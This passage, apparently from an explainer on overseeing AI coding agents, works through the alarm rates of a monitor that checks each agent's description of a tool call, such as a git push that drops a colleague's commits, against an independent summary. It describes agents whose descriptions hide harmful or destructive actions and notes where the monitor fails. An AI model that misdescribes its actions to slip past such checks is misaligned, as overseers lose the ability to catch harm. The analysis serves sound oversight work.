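About one alarm in seven would be correct, which is much better than the 1% chance that a call picked at random is harmful. Someone who investigated all 58 or so flagged calls could find 8 of the 10 harmful ones. But people might soon start dismissing the alarms, since about six in seven would be false. If only one call in 10,000 were harmful, about one alarm in 630 would be correct.

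Cutting false alarms would help more than catching the remaining two mismatches. If the comparison caught all 10 mismatches, the share of alarms that were correct would rise only from 14% to 17%. If it instead flagged as few harmless calls as Anthropic's automatic approver does, that share would rise to two thirds.

Some false alarms would come from incomplete descriptions. The honest agent's push removes an outdated commit from the server, but its description, "Sync the branch", omits this. The comparison would correctly flag the omission, even though the developer wants the push to go ahead. Asking agents to state any deletion or overwriting in their descriptions should reduce these alarms.

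The calculation also assumes that every harmful call has a misleading description, which is realistic only during an attack. In the earlier example of honest mistakes, 3 of the 10 harmful calls had descriptions that hid the harm. The comparison would catch an average of 2.4 of those and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

The other 7 harmful calls have accurate descriptions, so most of them would raise no alarm. If the mistaken agent had written "Overwrite main on the server, dropping 3 commits", its description would have matched the independent summary. The developer would still have to recognise that those commits were Ben's work and refuse the push.
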